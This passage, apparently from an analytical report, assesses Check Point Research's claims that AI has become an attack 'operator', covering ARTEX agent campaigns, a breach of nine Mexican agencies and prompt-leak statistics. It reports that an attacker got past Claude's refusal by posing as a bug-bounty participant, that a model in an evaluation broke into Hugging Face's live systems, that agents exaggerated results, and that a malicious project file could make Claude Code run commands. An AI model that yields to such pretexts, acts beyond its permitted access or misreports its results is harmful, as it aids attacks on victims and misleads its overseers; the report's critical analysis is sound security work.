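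Other counts support the scale that CPR reported. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) gave Censys's count of 1,465 exposed hosts on the same day as CPR's report. At least a tenth ran alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. This is only a rough clue to criminal use, because honest testers often keep similar tools. Such scans also miss copies behind firewalls and on private networks.

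The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that by December researchers had identified 8,427 exposed consoles by their internet addresses, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub. Withdrawing the original did not stop the tool from spreading. The December figure may not be directly comparable with CPR's 1,608, because servers change addresses and a total built up over weeks would be larger than a count of live systems on one day.

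The ten databases provide much more detail, but about a much smaller group. They make up less than 1% of the live systems CPR found, and CPR could read them only because their operators had mistakenly left them open. Such operators may also be careless about choosing targets, checking results and supervising agents, which could help explain both the long unsupervised runs and the $0.

Evidence about better organised attackers gives some reason to suspect such a bias. The campaigns in CPR's databases were mostly opportunistic and financially motivated. CrowdStrike, another security company, found a China-linked group using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, most of them government and defence bodies, in 11 days. Zorz reported that a human steered the agents at key decisions in that campaign. CPR's finding that operators mostly left the agents alone may therefore apply less to better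 organised attackers.

### Microsoft, the FBI and what CPR added

CrowdStrike reported criminal use of ARTEX before CPR did. On 7 October it said that an attacker, probably seeking money, had used ARTEX to breach a South Korean finance company. The developer denied involvement and closed the project the next day, by which time other users had made more than 12,000 copies. CrowdStrike had also seen an attacker's files before CPR did, because the attacker had left a directory open.

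Two weeks later, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed an attack on the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The attackers targeted customers of ConnectWise's backup service. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) quoted Microsoft's figures of more than 2,250 tenants (organisations' separate accounts in a cloud service) and 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

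Most of these attempts failed. However, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in several cases the group gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it. Microsoft and CPR both found that ARTEX works quickly but often fails. Microsoft could see attacks on its customers' accounts, so its evidence is stronger on harm to victims. CPR's evidence is stronger on how much the operators did themselves, because it was reading the attackers' own records.

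Amazon's findings, published on 13 November, are closer to CPR's on autonomy. Its investigators found groups stealing access keys for AI models and using those models to search for more keys. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said such operations ran "with minimal human intervention". Amazon's account makes it less likely that the unsupervised campaigns CPR reported were peculiar to ten badly configured systems, although human involvement evidently varies between groups.

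The same day, the FBI issued an advisory, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), warning of attacks across many industries, including thefts of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The advisory draws heavily on published research, so not everything in it counts as independent confirmation.

Some of what the FBI described closely matches CPR's findings, including the dominance of DeepSeek's Flash models on attackers' systems and a supply chain attack on iPhone app distribution through exposed cloud credentials. The FBI probably took at least some of this from CPR. It cited two references for the point about models, one of which it also cited for the South Korean attacks, so the point about models may have a second source.

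The FBI's figure of "over 1,600" exposed consoles is also close to CPR's 1,608. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, credited the FBI's figure to Censys, but Censys's published summary gives 1,465.

The FBI's first version stated that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, which was more alarming than the evidence supported. The text that appeared six days later as Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) stated that the compromise had led to "attempted sign-ins" to that number. This agrees much better with Microsoft's statement that most of the targeting failed.

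By 5 November, other companies had already established that criminals and a state-aligned group were using ARTEX, and that it could speed up real intrusions. CPR added evidence from ten operators' systems, which showed the goals they set, the models they chose, how rarely they intervened and how often their agents failed. This is much better evidence than the Hexstrike-AI screenshots, and it directly supports CPR's July claim that AI had moved from assisting attackers to operating for them.

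The FBI also wrote that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets. CPR's databases support this only in part. They show that starting a large campaign takes little effort, but a short list of instructions does not show how much the operator knew, and the operator who left agents to pursue 292 objectives made no money.

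## Trend reports, statistics and influence on the debate

In its annual AI report of 14 July 2026, four months before it published its ARTEX findings, CPR claimed that AI had gone "from assistant to operator" in cyber attacks. In the press release, Lotem Finkelstein recalled that a year earlier Check Point had called AI "a force multiplier for attackers", meaning that it made existing methods faster and cheaper.

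### From "force multiplier" to "operator"

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* dealt mainly with fraud, impersonation and the sorting of stolen data. CPR judged that malware developed by AI was still "in the early stages". Much of its evidence came from forum advertisements, and its researchers also spoke to someone selling an automated telephone system for scam calls, priced at about $20,000.

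CPR checked some of the sellers' claims. The makers of the infostealer Rhadamanthys advertised AI-powered text recognition, but CPR found that the feature used an older kind of machine learning, common in software that reads scanned documents. CPR was less sceptical of the ransomware group FunkSec. It wrote that the group's leader had "admitted" that AI powered at least 20% of its operations, though the leader was promoting an AI-themed brand and could just as well have been boasting.

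When the 2025 report came out, Finkelstein told Check Point's press office that "digital twins", AI replicas that could mimic a person's thought and behaviour, were "just around the corner". By July 2026 this had only partly come true. According to Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in*, CPR had by then found nearly every form of AI impersonation in real attacks or on sale to criminals, but not fully autonomous, interactive video.

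In January 2026, Check Point Research still used the description "force multiplier" as a heading in its general security report, but in May it titled a section of its digest "AI as Live Attack Operator".

In the January-February digest, Check Point Research reported "early signs" that criminals were using AI during attacks as well as to prepare them. The only tool it described in detail as an example, RAPTOR, is legitimate. Two months later, Check Point Research wrote that AI use had "advanced" to real-time deployment. Its three main criminal cases were the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, a mass-hacking operation called Bissa Scanner and a phishing service called EvilTokens.

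Other researchers had investigated all three cases. CPR added advertisements and announcements by the sellers of EvilTokens, screenshots from forums, and its own research into security flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cases varied in how much the AI did. In Bissa Scanner, the scanning software itself broke into more than 900 systems, while the operator used AI to understand and repair the software and to pick out the most valuable results.

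The advance between the two digests looks less sudden once the dates of the incidents are considered. The Mexican breach ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, mostly within the period of the first digest, and Bissa Scanner had been running since September 2025. Criminals had already been using AI in this way for months, and the digests differ largely because investigators had published more by the time of the second.

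In Check Point's Japanese press release about the digest of 17 September, *チェック・ポイント・リサーチ、AI脅威動向レポートを発表 サイバー脅威はAIをめぐり新たな段階へ* (2026), Sergey Shykevich said that AI is sometimes an almost autonomous participant in security incidents. According to the release, CPR confirmed the first case of "agentic ransomware", JADEPUFFER, in which a person started the operation and an AI model then carried out the whole extortion attempt. The release does not say who investigated the attack or what they recovered, so it is hard to tell whether CPR discovered it.

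Some of the most striking incidents in the September release did not involve criminals. During an evaluation, an OpenAI model found and exploited an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent. The incident is strong evidence that a model can carry out a long intrusion by itself, but it is little help in estimating how often criminals achieve this.

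### The qualifications behind the headlines

Digests from Check Point Research (CPR) contain a good deal of evidence that most criminals were getting much less out of AI. In the January-February issue, CPR wrote that forum users typically asked a model for malware as if they were using a search engine, and that their efforts remained "relatively unsophisticated".

Many of them wanted to run models on their own computers, where no company could monitor them or close their accounts. Forum members estimated that this would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months of training, and conceded that the models often made things up. One seller of hacking tools, who stood to benefit from an unrestricted model, found running one locally "more of a burden than something productive". RAPTOR's developers had found much the same in their own tests, where commercial models reliably produced code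 that compiled, while code from local models was "often broken".

CPR also noted that earlier AI services built for criminals had "largely failed to deliver on their promises". This was a considerable change of tone from 2025, when it wrote of a "new wave" of criminal models after WormGPT, such as GhostGPT and FraudGPT.

These findings are compatible with the July claim if "AI" there refers to a few well-documented operations, but the claim in the press release is about attackers in general. A Check Point executive was more careful in an interview for Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, saying that the change did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking. In the company's release, however, Finkelstein had described AI as running attacks "as a sole operation".

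According to Check Point's September digest, AI was finding software flaws much faster, but attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws found this way. CPR also observed that criminals were using AI as a sales pitch as well as a tool.

### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

CPR's main example of AI as an operator comes from the security company Gambit, which recovered files from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit's first findings appeared in February 2026. The company delayed the full report until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

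Gambit found that one person had broken into nine public bodies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) named the federal tax authority, the electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the victims. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records.

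The human operator chose the targets and got Claude to help after it initially refused. The attacker posed as a participant in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, and kept asking until they found a workaround that carried over from one session to the next. When Claude stopped being useful, the attacker turned to ChatGPT for advice on moving deeper into the network, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. The attacker also repeatedly asked where else to find government identity records. Gambit found both manual and automated techniques.

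SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code explored the agencies' networks, wrote code to exploit flaws and ran about 75% of the remote commands. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed data from the compromised servers, and the attacker used its output to give Claude new tasks. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told reporters that the AI had produced thousands of reports "telling the human operator exactly which internal targets to attack next".

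Check Point presented this as one of several intrusions with "minimal human direction between steps", but the figures in the March-April digest suggest closer supervision. Over 34 sessions, the attacker entered 1,088 prompts and the AI executed 5,317 commands, an average of 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt. Some prompts may have been very short, or pasted from GPT-4.1's reports, but someone was evidently at the keyboard much of the time. The unsupervised ARTEX campaigns were far closer to the July report's description.

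There is good evidence that AI was central to the breach. Gambit had the attacker's records, and Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, which supports the finding that the attacker used Claude. CPR's description of the attacker as financially motivated is less well supported. In February, Gambit had not linked the attack to any group, although it doubted that a foreign government was responsible.

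Check Point credited Gambit by name in its blog post about the digest, but not in the digest itself. It also made stronger claims in the post. It wrote that other attackers were "almost certainly" copying the method, but gave no example. The post ended with a list of six Check Point products.

### One in 31 prompts

The best-known figure in the January-February digest concerns employees' use of AI rather than criminals'. Check Point Research found that one in every 31 prompts sent to AI services from company networks, about 3.2%, posed a high risk of leaking sensitive data. Readers could easily mistake this for a measure of attacks because it appears in a list of findings about malware and hackers.

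Check Point's figures cover employees whose prompts it can inspect. Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025) attributed the previous year's figures to GenAI Protect, the company's product for monitoring employees' use of AI. CPR's 2026 digests describe the source less specifically, as corporate networks. Either way, the sample leaves out organisations without such monitoring. Companies that have it may handle more sensitive data than others, or may have trained their staff to be more careful, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

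Check Point also decides what counts as high risk, giving confidential business information, regulated data and source code as examples. A further 16% of prompts fell into a lower category, "potentially sensitive". CPR did not explain how it distinguished the two categories, how often its software misclassified prompts, or how many organisations it had studied. As with Check Point's attack counts, a change to the software could change the figure even if the prompts stayed the same.

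A risky prompt is also not the same as a leak, since an engineer might paste source code into an AI service that the employer has approved and that is contractually required to keep it confidential. Check Point acknowledged in its July release that most data exposure came from "ordinary, approved use, not from attacks".

CPR added that high-risk prompts affected 90% of organisations that regularly used AI tools. This follows almost automatically from the first figure. The average employee sent 69 prompts a month. If each prompt had a 3.2% chance of being high risk, independently of the others, an organisation that sent just 100 would have a 96% chance of sending at least one high-risk prompt.

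The figure has changed considerably between publications:

| Published | Share of prompts at high risk | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| April 2025 | 1 in 80 (1.25%) | Check Point Research |
| January 2026 | 1 in 41 (2.4%) | TechIntelPro, reporting Check Point's figures |
| March 2026 | 1 in 31 (3.2%) | Check Point Research |
| May 2026 | 1 in 28 (3.6%) | Check Point Research |
| July 2026 | up from 2% to 4% in a year | Check Point Research |
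| September 2026 | 1 in 36 (2.8%) | Check Point |

The figures rose for more than a year, and the increase was large enough that it probably reflects a real change, either in employees' behaviour or in how Check Point measured it. CPR interpreted the rise inconsistently. In May it called the change from 3.2% to 3.6% "modest" and the overall risk "stable", but in July it made the doubling from 2% to 4% a headline finding. The September figure was lower than the figures for both early 2026 periods, but the press release presented it as evidence of a continuing problem and did not mention the fall.

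### How the claim compares with other assessments

Companies that run AI models can see misuse in their own logs, which gives them evidence that Check Point Research (CPR) lacks. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's threat intelligence group found that attackers were using its Gemini models to work more productively but were not yet developing new capabilities. Drawing on Google's research, CPR's 2025 report listed the tasks for which state-linked groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, but it left out the conclusion that they had gained no new capabilities. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models similarly found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to gain speed.

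The following month, Anthropic described a larger change, estimating that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the work in the Chinese-linked espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. Claude was already an operator in the sense used in CPR's July 2026 report. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented data, much as the ARTEX agents later mistook successful replies for stolen money. But Anthropic had published no technical traces, so CPR could reasonably argue that the Mexican files were better evidence.

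In another case, Amazon's analysts found that a Russian-speaking attacker had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more cautious in its May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027. It expected AI to make intrusions more effective and more frequent, but considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The Hugging Face incident has probably overtaken that forecast in terms of technical capability, and JADEPUFFER may have done so for crime, depending on how advanced the attack was. The NCSC also expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which closely matches CPR's later reports.

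CPR's 2025 description was close to what Google, OpenAI and the NCSC were reporting, and by July 2026 several independent investigations supported the view that AI could do most of the hands-on work in an intrusion. The evidence for a general change among criminals was weaker, because the outside cases mostly involved the attackers who had gone furthest with AI, and the forum studies covered ordinary users who had gained much less from it.

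### The attack on Check Point's own customers

In November 2026, the security company GreyNoise reported a campaign against Check Point Security Management Servers, which organisations use to control their Check Point firewalls. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* traced stolen data from 24 of these servers, belonging to at least 22 organisations in fields such as finance, energy and government. The attacker copied firewall databases and security certificates, and issued commands to unload security policies, which would disable a firewall.

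GreyNoise inferred from the attacker's behaviour that the attacker had used language models and AI agents. Much of the activity was automated, with at least 30 scripts, and some was oddly inefficient. At one point the attacker had direct access to a server but broke into it again by the original route, which GreyNoise thought might reflect poor coordination between agents. Ordinary automation, or two people who failed to talk to each other, could produce the same pattern. GreyNoise also saw a person working directly on the systems, taking regular breaks that would fit a working day in East or South-East Asia. It did not report finding prompts or agent logs like those from Mexico.

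The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026) uses "suspected" in its headline but states the use of AI as fact in its opening. The case clearly shows a serious intrusion, but it only weakly supports CPR's trend claim.

According to ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* (2026), Check Point replied that the attackers had used a login flaw it had disclosed in July with a warning that it was being exploited. GreyNoise watched the attackers use this flaw in October but could not establish how or when the first break-ins had happened. The campaign was awkward for a company that sells protection against AI-driven attacks, though a flaw in its products is not evidence that CPR's research is wrong.

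### Who used CPR's work

Europol, the EU's police agency, cited CPR's December 2022 demonstration in its March 2023 report, *ChatGPT: The Impact of Large Language Models on Law Enforcement*, to show that ChatGPT could help produce every stage of an attack. The demonstration supported that claim, but it did not test Europol's further claim that such help was invaluable to criminals with little technical knowledge.

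The 2026 reports reached the public mainly through the trade press. Help Net Security summarised the July report and quoted Finkelstein's claim that the barrier of expertise was "disappearing", without seeking an outside opinion. Defense One also relied on Check Point for its account of the attacks, but it interviewed Shykevich and put the remark about full autonomy near the top. It also reported that attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring had revealed most of the cases, so its readers got a more accurate picture than readers of the press release.

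Governments were changing their rules at about the same time, but the documents give little evidence that CPR influenced them. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its deadlines for fixing software flaws, allowing three days for the most dangerous and up to 60 for others. CISA said that AI services could help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. CPR had raised the same concern in its May digest, but Defense One's account does not attribute the decision to CPR, and many other organisations had given similar warnings. In its July release, Check Point cited shorter government deadlines as evidence for its argument. The FBI's ARTEX advisory probably drew on CPR's findings, but it gave warnings and advice and did not impose new rules.

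CPR's influence is easiest to show where it reported a specific flaw to the company that could fix it. Its researchers found that a malicious project file could make Claude Code run commands or expose a developer's access key. CPR recorded two formally catalogued vulnerabilities from this work, both since patched. The research led to a change in a widely used product, as did CPR's work on a data leak in ChatGPT, which OpenAI fixed that February.
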